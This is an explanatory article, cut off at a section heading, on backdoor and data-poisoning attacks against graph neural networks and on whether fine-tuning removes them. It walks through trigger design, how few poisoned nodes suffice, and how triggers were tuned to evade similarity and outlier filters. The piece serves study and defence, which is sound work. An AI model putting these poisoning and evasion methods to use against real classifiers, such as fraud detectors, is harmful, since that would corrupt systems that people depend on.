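# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and whether fine-tuning on a few clean examples removes them

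## Graph neural networks, poisoned training data and backdoors

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of objects and the links between them. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. Someone with a backdoored model may want to remove the backdoor without discarding the model. The method that takes the least effort is fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on a few examples that its owner trusts.

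### Graphs and the networks that classify them

A graph has nodes, which stand for objects, and edges, which stand for the links between them. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers describing the object. In a payment network, accounts are nodes and transfers are edges, and the features might include how many transfers an account receives. Money laundering tends to leave patterns in this network, such as many accounts paying into one, or money moving in a circle. Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026) point out in *Tide* that such patterns are hard to detect when an analyst looks at transactions one at a time. Deciding whether an account belongs to a launderer is node classification, in which the model labels single nodes inside one large graph. A molecule is a much smaller graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Deciding whether it is toxic is graph classification,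 in which each example is a whole graph with one label.

GNNs are now the default model wherever data have this relational form, according to a survey by Bahi (2026), *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. A GNN gives each node a representation, a vector that starts out as the node's features. In each round of message passing, every node updates its representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and every node uses the same learned update, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. After k rounds, a node's representation reflects everything up to k links away. In node classification, the model predicts the label from the node's final representation. In graph classification, it first pools the final representations of all the nodes into one vector, for instance by adding them up. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018)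 call this step the readout in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*.

One of the most widely used designs is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its layer number l computes

Z(l) = σ( D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) Z(l-1) W(l) )

Here Z(l) is a table whose rows are the nodes' representations after layer l, and Z(0) is the table of input features. A is the adjacency matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, except on the diagonal, where every entry is 1. These self-connections let each node keep part of its old representation. D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of row i of A. W(l) is the matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces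 negative numbers with zero.

Multiplying by A sums the representations in each node's neighbourhood, and the two factors of D scale the contributions so that neighbour j's has weight 1/√(d_i d_j) at node i, where d is degree. An account with three neighbours has degree 4, counting its self-connection. A neighbour with no other links has degree 2, so its weight is 1/√8, about 0.35. A neighbour of degree 100 has weight 1/√400, or 0.05, and the account's own previous representation has weight 0.25. A new neighbour with few links can therefore outweigh the account itself, which is part of why a small trigger has any influence.

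Three other architectures recur in the backdoor literature. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues sums the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, then passes the sum and the node's own representation through a small neural network. Summing lets it distinguish a node with two identical neighbours from a node with five. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much each neighbour should count by computing a weight from the features of the two nodes. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which samples a fixed number of neighbours, aggregates their representations and joins the result to the node's own. GraphSAGE can also classify nodes that joined the graph after training, which suits a payment network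 where new accounts keep opening. The money-laundering detector in *Amatriciana* (2025) builds on GraphSAGE.

Node classifiers often learn from very few labels. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, while message passing used the features and citations of every paper. An attacker who controlled 14 of those labels would control a tenth of the labels used in training.

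### What a backdoor is

Backdoor research began growing quickly in 2017, with work on image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early demonstration in which a small square in the corner of a handwritten digit image made the classifier give the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. Two groups applied the idea to graphs in 2020.

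To state the definition, let F be the model that honest training would have produced and F̃ the backdoored one. Let x be an input, x ⊕ δ the same input with the trigger δ added, and y_t the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, set two conditions:

F̃(x) = F(x)

F̃(x ⊕ δ) = y_t

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. Real attacks meet both only approximately. On a graph, the trigger is usually a few added nodes and edges, altered node features, or both.

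An attacker can obtain such a model with ordinary training. The only peculiarity is that the loss, the quantity that training minimises, has two terms:

minimise over w: E_clean[ ℓ(F_w(x), y) ] + λ · E_poison[ ℓ(F_w(x′), y_t) ]

Here w is the model's weights, and ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label supplied. The first term is the average loss on clean examples with their true labels y. The second is the average loss on poisoned examples x′, which contain the trigger and carry the target label, and λ sets how much this term counts. Lowering one term barely raises the other as long as clean data rarely contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) chose random subgraphs as triggers because a model can easily associate a pattern unique to the poisoned graphs with one label.

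An attacker can choose λ only if they run the training. If they can only add poisoned examples to someone else's data, the victim minimises the whole sum without knowing that it has two parts. For node classification, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) writes the victim's loss as two unweighted sums, one over the labelled nodes and one over the poisoned nodes. The number of poisoned nodes then sets the relative weight of the second sum, as λ would. In most such attacks the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned examples, but clean-label attacks leave every training label correct.

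A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a test input that an attacker alters until an honestly trained model gets it wrong. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) places adversarial examples at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Backdoors need this extra access, but they make the later attack easier. Many attacks that alter graph structure must work out the best edges to add or delete for each target node, which Dai and colleagues say takes computation that grows with the square of the number of nodes. An attacker who has planted a backdoor only has to attach the trigger.

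The distinction between adversarial examples and backdoors also matters for repair. Models trained on clean data still have adversarial examples, so clean data alone does not eliminate them. A model learns a backdoor from particular training data and would not have it otherwise, which gives some reason to hope that further training could remove it.

### Three situations a defender may face

A defender's options depend on how the backdoor got in, because the defender has different materials to work with in each case. In the table, "clean set" means the trusted, untampered examples.

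| Situation | Model | Training graph | Clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim trains on a poisoned graph | Yes, along with the training procedure | Yes, with false parts in unknown places | Only if someone has verified some examples |
| The victim receives a finished backdoored model | Yes, with its weights | No | A small one, from validation or public data |
| The victim adapts a backdoored pre-trained model | The attacker's encoder and the victim's own classifier | Data for the new task, but no pre-training data | The new task's examples, if they are untampered |

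Poisoned graphs are a realistic worry wherever outsiders supply the data. Dai and colleagues give the example of detecting malicious users on a social network. Many labels there come from user reports, so an attacker can file false reports, and can also attach triggers by linking fake accounts to real users. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes victims who collect the poisoned data themselves by crawling a public network. Such a victim can often retrain the model, but retraining on the same graph would reintroduce the backdoor, so the victim has to find the tampered parts first. Because nodes in a graph are connected, deleting a suspicious one changes the representations of the nodes around it, and keeping only the verified nodes may leave too few labels and edges to train a useful model.

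When a finished model comes from a third party, the original training data usually stay with the supplier. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *No Matter What You Do*. They assume that the attacker fully controls the training data and the training process. The defender knows neither which graphs the attacker tampered with nor what the target class is, and has only a limited portion of the validation data, or public data from elsewhere. In their experiments, the clean set can be as small as 1%. They add that discarding the model is not always viable, given what it cost to obtain. Even a well-funded victim may be unable to get the original data. In payment networks, for example, transaction records are fragmented across banks for privacy reasons, as *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) explains. A bank that bought a laundering detector trained on other banks' records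 could therefore not gather those records to train a replacement.

Pre-trained models add a complication, because the victim changes the model before using it. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) divides the system into a pre-trained encoder, which turns a graph into numerical representations, and a classifier, often a single layer, which maps those representations to labels. A chemist might download an encoder trained on molecules in general, add a classifier for toxicity, and train on the toxicity data available. The chemist can train both parts (full-tuning) or only the classifier (partial-tuning). If the encoder is backdoored, partial-tuning leaves its weights unchanged, while full-tuning alters them, so the chemist may fine-tune a backdoored encoder without intending it as a defence. Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which classifier or kind of tuning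 the victim will use, but has a small sample of data from the victim's task.

Retraining from scratch would mean pre-training a new encoder, but victims reuse encoders because they lack the labelled graphs or computing budget to do that. NIST warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models. It is less clear how far this will apply to graphs. Bahi finds suggestive but unsettled evidence that general-purpose "graph foundation models" are fundamentally different from task-specific networks.

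### Measuring the attack and the repair

Researchers report the same two numbers in all three situations. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In one of the 2020 experiments by Zhang, Jia and colleagues on detecting fake Twitter accounts, the backdoored model had an ASR of 90% and had lost only 3 percentage points of clean accuracy. A repair should lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Either goal is easy to meet alone. For example, a model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero but may be useless.

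An attack success rate (ASR) needs to be compared with that of a clean model, one that never saw poisoned data. Gao and colleagues define ASR over test inputs in general, while Zhang, Jia and colleagues count only inputs whose true label is not the target class. On a task with two equally common classes, a perfectly accurate clean model that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 50% under the first definition and zero under the second. Even under the second, a clean model that misclassifies a quarter of the counted inputs as the target class has an ASR of about 25%. An ASR of 20% after a repair may therefore indicate a surviving backdoor on one dataset but not on another.

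Researchers can compute the ASR because they planted the trigger themselves. A real defender does not know the trigger and can measure only clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues stress that clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor that stays inactive on clean inputs.

Fine-tuning has the same blind spot. A defender who fine-tunes on a clean set minimises only the first term of the loss given above. The clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly penalise the model for predicting y_t when a trigger appears. The backdoor weakens only if the changes that fit the model to the clean examples also happen to disrupt it. With plenty of clean data, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues observe in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, fine-tuning comes close to retraining the model, and removing the backdoor is relatively straightforward. Defenders in the situations above rarely have that much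 data. They may have a few per cent of the original quantity, or a handful of labelled examples per class, and it is an open question whether so few clean examples can remove the backdoor.

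## Theory: how message passing carries a trigger to a prediction

An attacker can make a model mislabel an account by linking a new node to it, without altering the account itself. Message passing carries the new node's features into the target's representation, and the model's weights turn the altered representation into a label. Neighbors can influence predictions this way even in a model trained on clean data, but poisoned training adds weights that predict the target class when one particular pattern arrives through message passing.

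Fine-tuning adjusts only the model's weights. In a GCN, it cannot change how much each neighbour counts in message passing, because the graph's structure alone determines that. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) uses a single node as the trigger. The backdoored model misclassifies a target node when an edge connects it to the trigger node and behaves normally without the edge, although the weights are the same in both cases.

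### Measuring one node's influence on another

Let h_v be the representation of node v after k rounds of message passing, and let x_u be the features of node u. The influence of u on v is the derivative ∂h_v/∂x_u, the rate at which h_v changes with x_u. Both are vectors, so the derivative is a matrix. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, sum the absolute values of its entries to get one score for each u, then divide each score by the total over all nodes so that the scores sum to 1.

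They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, these shares are in expectation the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at v and takes k steps. At each step it moves to a neighbour or stays where it is, all with equal probability. The proof uses the chain rule. A change in x_u reaches v along every k-step path between them, and each step multiplies the change by that layer's weight matrix and divides it by the number of values in the average. Summing over paths gives

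E[∂h_v/∂x_u] = ρ · (W_k ··· W_1) · P_k(v, u)

where P_k(v, u) is the probability that the walk from v is at u after k steps. The weight matrices are the same for every u, so they cancel when the scores become shares. In the formula P_k is the channel, which depends only on the graph, and the product of the W's is the response, which depends only on training.

The theorem assumes that the GCN takes plain averages, counting a node and each of its neighbours equally, and that every path through the network's nonlinear units is active with the same probability, ρ. Kipf and Welling's degree-based weights give nearly the same result when u and v have similar degrees. Xu and colleagues also mapped influence in trained GCNs, and the maps looked close to those of random walks. The assumption about ρ is least plausible in a backdoored model, because training may have produced units that switch on only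 when trigger features arrive.

The trigger's influence on v depends on how the attacker connects it. Suppose v has one original neighbour, the attacker links one trigger node to v, and neither node has other links. In a two-layer model, the trigger node has 28% of the influence on v. If the trigger is instead a triangle of three nodes, with only one linked to v, its share is 36%. Adding more nodes behind that edge cannot raise the share above 44%, because the walk can enter the trigger only through that edge. Linking all three nodes of the triangle to v raises the share to 57%.

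*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack called DPGBA on the citation network Cora, where a single edge connected its three-node trigger to the target. The ASR rose from 74.81% with one trigger node to 92.44% with three and 97.30% with five, and each added node contributed less than the one before. Larger triggers may also be easier for a model to recognise, so the experiment does not isolate influence.

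Derivatives also miss effects that nodes have only in combination. Yang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that counts the trigger nodes present and passes on only the excess over a threshold. With three trigger nodes and a threshold of two, the target class's score rises only when all three are present. They also prove that if a trigger changes the class scores by Θ, the nodes' separate effects or their joint effects must come to at least Θ/2. The proof assumes that a successful trigger changes the scores by a large amount.

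### Why nodes with few neighbours are easy targets

Suppose a node and its three neighbours each have a single feature equal to 1, so the average of the four values is 1. The attacker links one more node, with feature −9, and the average becomes (4 − 9)/5 = −1. If positive averages lead to the label "launderer" and negative ones to "legitimate", the added node has changed the label.

With 99 such neighbours instead of three, the same added node leaves the average at (100 − 9)/101, or 0.90. The attacker would need 25 nodes with feature −9, or one node with feature −201, to bring the average down to −1.

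Statisticians measure this weakness of averages with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates it for message passing. For a mean over n clean values it is 1/(n + 1), so adding one bad input is enough however large n is. For a median it is 1/2, and the median of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9 is still 1. The breakdown point allows bad inputs to have infinite features. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) points out that an attacker who adds edges on a real graph can't use such features, and when features are bounded, having more neighbours does limit how far one bad input can move the mean.

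Even so, adding one edge is often enough to change a prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN with no backdoor on each of two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and then tried every possible single-edge change at every node. Adding one well-chosen edge changed the predicted label of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, while deleting an edge did so for only about 14%.

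Degree has a large effect in practice. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), the average misclassification rate under attack on Cora was nearly 0.9 for nodes with one neighbour and negligible for nodes with 14 or 15. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that most nodes in both of its datasets had few neighbours. Models with defences were still less accurate on those nodes, and the gap was sometimes even wider than in undefended models. An ASR averaged over a whole graph can therefore be a poor estimate of the ASR for the well-connected accounts that a bank may care about most.

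A GCN protects high-degree targets somewhat less than plain averaging would, because its degree-based weights give more influence to neighbours with few links of their own, such as most fake accounts. *Structack* (2021) attributes the small influence of high-degree nodes on their neighbours to this normalisation, and warns that it can make GNNs more vulnerable to attack from low-degree nodes.

Replacing the mean with something closer to a median helps against outliers. The robust average of Geisler and colleagues made their models three times as robust to adversarial edges on the citation network Cora ML, and eight times as robust for low-degree nodes. Its guarantee holds only while the attacker controls less than half of the inputs. A node with one genuine neighbour has two genuine inputs, counting its own features, so the guarantee no longer holds once an attacker adds two fake neighbours.

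### Triggers that resemble their neighbours

A feature of −9 among values of 1 is easy to spot. Dai and colleagues therefore require every edge in and around their triggers to join nodes with similar features. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the added node's feature in the example had to be at least 0.5, the average could fall only to 0.90, and the label would not change.

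Training can make up for this if nodes have more than one feature. Let every honest node have features (1, 0) and the trigger node (1, 0.5), a cosine similarity of 0.89. A target with three honest neighbours then averages (1, 0.1). If poisoned training produces a score equal to the first feature minus 20 times the second, the target's score drops from 1 to −1, as before. With 99 honest neighbours it drops only to 0.90, also as before. The large weight on the second feature replaces the extreme feature value used earlier, so the trigger can resemble an honest node.

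The trade-off has a general form. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, study an attacker who adds the same change ε to the features of every node in a set S. Under assumptions like those of the random-walk theorem, node j switches from its correct class y to another class c when

Σ_(i in S) P_k(j, i) > (H_y − H_c) / ((W_c − W_y) · ε)

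The left side is the combined influence of the altered nodes on j. H_y − H_c is the margin by which the correct class led before the attack, and the denominator is the advantage for class c that the weights produce from the change ε. In the two-feature example, the margin is 1 and the denominator is 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the influence has to exceed 0.1. One added node exceeds this on a target with three clean neighbours, where its influence is 0.2, but not on a target with 99, where its influence is about 0.01.

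Ma and colleagues analysed attacks on models trained on clean data, which alone determines the denominator. Poisoning lets an attacker raise it. Fine-tuning would have to lower it again, and the two-feature example shows why that may not happen. The second feature always averages zero on clean nodes, so the weight of −20 has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. Fine-tuning on any number of clean nodes would leave the weight at −20, unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights towards zero, as some do. Real triggers share features with clean data, so fine-tuning will change some of the weights involved, but how much this weakens the backdoor has to be measured experimentally.

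There is direct evidence that message passing can't make a trigger work unless the model has also learned to respond to it. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027) tested existing attacks without letting them change labels, so triggers appeared only on training nodes that already belonged to the target class. With 100 poisoned nodes on the citation network Pubmed, four attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of between 22.2% and 71.1%, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed none of these by more than a percentage point. The clean neighbours already explained the correct labels, so the model could fit them without relying much on the trigger. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three most important nodes behind a prediction, and attacks with a higher share also had a higher ASR.

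They also derive an upper limit on the chance that a triggered node receives the target label:

P ≤ exp( − n (½ − γ)² ‖Wμ_t − Wμ_y‖² / (2 d S² ‖W‖²) )

Here n is the number of important neighbours, γ is the trigger's share of them (below one half), μ_t and μ_y are the average features of the target class and the true class, d is the number of features, and S is the largest value a feature can take. The limit falls as n grows and rises as γ approaches one half. When d is in the hundreds, the exponent is tiny unless the two classes differ in most features, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction of these effects than for predicting an ASR.

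Some triggers influence predictions even without poisoned training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, removed DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained a two-layer GCN on the rest and attached triggers to test nodes. The ASR on Cora was 34.72%, compared with 14.29% for picking one of the seven classes at random. These triggers imitate typical neighbours of the target class, so attaching them should make a model that has learned the task well more likely to predict that class. Removing the backdoor completely would still leave this part of the ASR.

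### Nodes two links away, depth and attention

The trigger also influences the target's other neighbours. In the small case above, where the trigger node and the clean neighbour a are both connected to the target v, the two-step walk from a reaches the trigger with probability 1/2 × 1/3. The trigger therefore has about 17% of the influence on a, which the attacker did not modify. If v had 99 clean neighbours, the trigger's share would be about 0.5%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a cascading failure, in which a corrupted neighbour passes on its corrupted representation.

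Xi and colleagues treat this spread as part of the attack. In their node-classification experiments, they tried to make a K-layer model assign the target class to every unlabelled node within K links of the trigger. The ASR was 89.7% on a graph of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% on a graph of Facebook pages. They measured the loss of clean accuracy only on nodes further away. They therefore count misclassified nodes near the trigger as successes, whereas a study that counts only the nodes the trigger is attached to would record the others as lost accuracy, if at all.

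Message passing also makes it harder to define a clean set. A node with a verified label may be two links from a trigger, in which case the trigger slightly affects its representation. Fine-tuning on that node would train the model to predict the correct label despite the trigger's influence. This could help remove the backdoor, although the trigger's signal is much weaker there than at the target node.

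Adding layers lets a trigger reach more nodes but usually reduces its influence on each. In the dense core of a social network, a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Beyond that depth, every node in the core has almost equal influence on every other. In sparse, tree-like parts, the walk stays near its starting point for much longer. Most node classifiers, however, have few layers. When Xu and colleagues tested GCNs with one to six layers on Cora and Citeseer, two layers worked best on both, and at that depth an immediate neighbour still has a large share of the influence. Shortcut connections that let a node keep more of its own representation correspond to a walk that more often remains at its current node, which reduces the trigger's share.

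Attention has a larger effect, because the model learns how much weight to give each neighbour, which biases the walk. If a graph attention network gave the node with feature −9 half of the total weight, the average would be −4 whether the target had three neighbours or 99, so a high degree would no longer protect it. If the network gave that node 2%, the average would stay at 0.80 even with three neighbours. Poisoned training can push attention towards the trigger, so in these models the attacker may increase the trigger's weight as well as the model's response to it. Fine-tuning can in principle reduce that weight again, which it cannot do in a GCN.

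### Triggers in whole-graph classification

In graph classification, the trigger must also still be detectable after the readout, where the model pools the features of all the nodes. Suppose the attacker replaces three nodes with trigger nodes that have features (1, 0.5), and every other node has (1, 0). Ignoring message passing, mean pooling gives a second feature of 0.09 for a molecule of 16 atoms, the average size in one of the chemical datasets that Xi and colleagues used, and 0.0003 for an Android program of 5,737 nodes, the average size in another dataset. Sum pooling gives 1.5 for both.

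A model that pools by summing can apply one threshold to graphs of every size, while a model that averages needs a very large weight to detect the trigger in a large graph. This advantage depends on the second feature being close to zero in clean graphs, because any variation in that feature among ordinary nodes also adds up and can hide the trigger in a large graph. Message passing helps the attacker because nodes near the trigger pick up its features before pooling.

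Large graphs have offered little protection in experiments. On graphs of Windows programs averaging 606 nodes, the attack of Xi and colleagues had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Their simplest variant, which gave every graph the same trigger with identical features on all the trigger's nodes, reached 87.2%. Raising the trigger size from two to six nodes increased the ASR of every variant they tried. They suggest that larger triggers are easier for the model to distinguish from clean graphs.

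### Whether graphs are more vulnerable than images

Several papers on graph attacks suggest that graphs are harder to defend than images, though they mostly offer arguments rather than measurements. Geisler and colleagues reason that an attacker can change a graph's edges as well as its features, and that a GNN relies on fragile averages in addition to having the usual weaknesses of a neural network. Yang and colleagues observe that people can often see that an image is mislabeled, but few could tell a node's true class from its features and links. They add that a graph trigger can have any shape and size and be placed anywhere in the graph.

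These are sensible reasons to expect graph models to be more vulnerable than image models, but success rates do not show that they are. The early image backdoor that used a small square as its trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and few graph attacks exceed that. The comparison means little in either direction, since the tasks, the models and the amount of poison differ. A fair test would have to limit both attackers equally, and it is unclear how many changed pixels are equivalent to one changed edge.

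Message passing can also describe computation on images, since Xu and colleagues note that an image is a regular graph in which each pixel has the same small number of neighbours. Image and graph attacks differ more clearly in the access they require. An image trigger has to overwrite pixels in the image that the attacker wants misclassified, whereas an attacker on a graph can change the predicted label of someone else's account by linking to it, and can choose how many links to add.

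Defenders can also use homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be similar. Many graphs have it, so an edge between very different nodes is suspicious. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges with the least similar endpoints from a large citation network, the success rate of Xi and colleagues' attack fell from 94.8% to 1.4%. This result led Dai's team to design triggers that resemble their neighbours, which are much harder to detect from homophily.

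Edges are also discrete. If one edge connects a trigger to its target, deleting that edge removes the whole trigger, so some defences drop edges and watch for predictions that change sharply. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that deleting trigger edges changed predictions much more than deleting clean ones, but most of the difference disappeared when two edges joined the trigger to the target and they deleted one at a time. Discrete features can also hinder an attacker. Xi and colleagues suspect that their ASR was lower on Facebook than on Bitcoin because every Facebook feature is either 0 or 1, so an attacker can't finely adjust them. But they expect discrete structure to make it harder for a defender to search a suspect model for its trigger.

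Finally, clean neighbours tend to carry similar information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that if every edge is equally likely to be deleted, the expected result of averaging over a clean node's neighbours does not change. A poisoned node that loses its trigger edge, however, loses the one neighbour its prediction depended on. The theorem concerns the average over many random deletions, so any single deletion can still give a misleading result. This is most likely at nodes with only one or two clean neighbours, which are also the easiest to attack.

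## Poisoning experiments: how little of the training data must be changed

In one of the first backdoor studies on graph neural networks, in 2020, poisoning 5% of the training graphs gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 75% to 82%. By 2023, an attacker could reach about 97% by poisoning 160 nodes in a network of 169,343. Better triggers and a more careful choice of which nodes to poison both contributed to the improvement.

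### Fixed random triggers

In their 2020 experiments on graph classification, Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a random subgraph as the trigger. To poison a graph, they picked some of its nodes at random, replaced the links among them with the trigger's links, and changed the graph's label to the target class. The trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, and each pair of its nodes had an 80% chance of being linked. In the Twitter dataset, where each graph is the network around one account, they put a 13-node trigger in about 49 of the 987 training graphs.

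They also measured how much of the attack's success came from the poison. The first four rows of the table give the share of graphs from other classes that received the target label.

| | Bitcoin transactions | Twitter accounts | Scientific collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger added | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
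| Backdoored model, trigger added (ASR) | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Clean accuracy, clean and backdoored model | 73%, 70% | 71%, 69% | 78%, 75% |

On two of the three datasets, the trigger fooled a clean model about half the time. Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by 27 percentage points on Bitcoin and 23 on the collaboration graphs, compared with 58 on Twitter. A repair that brought the success rate on the collaboration graphs down to 52%, the clean model's rate, would therefore have removed the whole backdoor.

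The models learned to recognize a type of subgraph rather than one exact subgraph. When the attackers drew a new random subgraph for every Twitter graph, the attack success rate was 81%, almost the same as with a fixed trigger. The trigger's position mattered much more. Placing it on nodes that already had many links to each other cut the success rate on Twitter from 82% to 28%, presumably because replacing one dense set of links with another changes the graph little.

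### Triggers made for each input

In an attack called GTA, Xi and colleagues trained a small neural network to design a different trigger for each graph, rather than using one fixed trigger. They alternated between training this network to make triggered graphs resemble the target class in the model's internal representations and training the model to leave the representations of clean graphs unchanged.

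The node classification experiment compared three versions of the attack. In the simplest, every trigger was identical and all its nodes had the same features. In the second, the trigger was still the same everywhere, but the attacker optimised its links and each node's features separately. In the third, the attacker tailored each trigger to its surroundings. The attack success rates were 52.1%, 68.6% and 89.7% respectively on the Bitcoin network, and 42.6%, 59.6% and 69.1% on Facebook pages. With tailored triggers, clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points on Bitcoin and 2.4 on Facebook, no more than with the other two versions.

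These results don't measure how much data an attacker must poison, because Xi and colleagues assumed an attacker who changes the weights of a pre-trained model but not the victim's own training data. Later researchers turned GTA into a poisoning attack by using its trigger generator to alter training graphs, and the GTA figures below come from those versions.

### Fewer poisoned nodes

Dai and colleagues measured how many poisoned nodes the early attacks need in a large graph. They used a citation network of 169,343 papers from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), with three-node triggers and GraphSAGE as the victim's model. With 80 poisoned nodes, the random-subgraph attack almost never worked, and GTA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 37.4%. With 800, the random-subgraph attack reached an ASR of up to 54.3% and GTA up to 82.7%. With 2,400, they reached up to 85.9% and 94.8%, respectively.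 A few triggers have little effect in a large graph because it contains so much clean data.

Both attacks chose their poisoned nodes at random. Dai and colleagues suspected that this wastes effort because an attacker may poison many nodes that are nearly alike. Their attack, UGBA, clusters the nodes outside the target class by representation and looks for typical nodes in each cluster. It avoids nodes with many links, because a false label there would also affect the neighbours and might noticeably lower clean accuracy.

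UGBA also trains a trigger generator, but penalizes it for links in or around the trigger that join dissimilar nodes. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, so it trains the generator against a substitute model, called a surrogate. It alternately trains the surrogate on the poisoned graph and adjusts the generator so that its triggers fool the surrogate more often. With 160 poisoned nodes in the OGB network, UGBA reached an average ASR of 96.59% against GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models. With the same number, GTA reached 75.01%, and the two versions of the random-subgraph attack reached 0.65% and 11.26%.

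UGBA's similarity penalty uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors but ignores their length, so (10, 5) is exactly as similar to (1, 0) as (1, 0.5) is. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's generator produced triggers with unusually large features, which the penalty did not prevent. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the poisoned Pubmed citation network. Autoencoders reconstruct unusual nodes badly, so they removed the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. The ASR fell from 92.3% to zero for UGBA and from 86.6% to zero for GTA, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

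Zhang and Dai's own attack, DPGBA, trains the trigger generator against a detector until the detector can no longer reliably separate trigger nodes from typical clean ones. This training alone weakened the attack, because a model learns an ordinary-looking pattern less readily than an extreme one. Zhang and Dai therefore also trained the generator to make triggered nodes resemble each other, and the target class, in the surrogate model's representations. With this addition, the attack success rate stayed above 90% under the same outlier filter.

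The next table gives the results of both attacks without any defence, using three-node triggers throughout. The fifth column is based on the assumption that a tenth of all nodes had genuine labels, as in the split both teams describe. The figures in brackets in the last column are the accuracy of a model trained on the clean graph.

| Network | Attack | Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | Share of training labels | ASR | Clean accuracy |
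|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 10 | 0.37% | about 4% | 96.95% | 83.90% (83.09%) |
| Cora | DPGBA | 10 | 0.37% | about 4% | 96.7% | 83.6% (83.9%) |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 40 | 0.20% | about 2% | 92.27% | 85.06% (84.86%) |
| Pubmed | DPGBA | 40 | 0.20% | about 2% | 92.6% | 85.1% (85.1%) |
| Flickr | UGBA | 80 | 0.09% | about 1% | 97.43% | 46.09% (46.40%) |
| Flickr | DPGBA | 160 | 0.18% | about 2% | 96.4% | 45.9% (46.0%) |
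| OGB | UGBA | 160 | 0.09% | about 1% | 96.59% | 64.10% (65.50%) |
| OGB | DPGBA | 565 | 0.33% | about 3% | 95.1% | 65.6% (65.9%) |

The attacks look about ten times smaller as a share of all nodes than as a share of labelled nodes. The share of labelled nodes is more informative for a classifier, because only labelled nodes enter its loss. Neither figure counts the trigger nodes. Poisoning 160 nodes with three-node triggers adds 480 fake nodes to the graph, and poisoning 565 adds 1,695. These would be fake papers in a citation network or fake accounts in a social network.

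Blending in also seems to require more poisoned nodes. DPGBA used three and a half times as many as UGBA on the OGB network. When Zhang and Dai gave UGBA the same number, it reached 98.2%, three points more than DPGBA. Part of DPGBA's success does not come from the poison, because even a clean model responds to its triggers to some extent, as in the Cora test described earlier.

Clean accuracy barely moves in any row, and in two of them the backdoored model is slightly more accurate than the clean one.

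### How a model learns a trigger when no label is false

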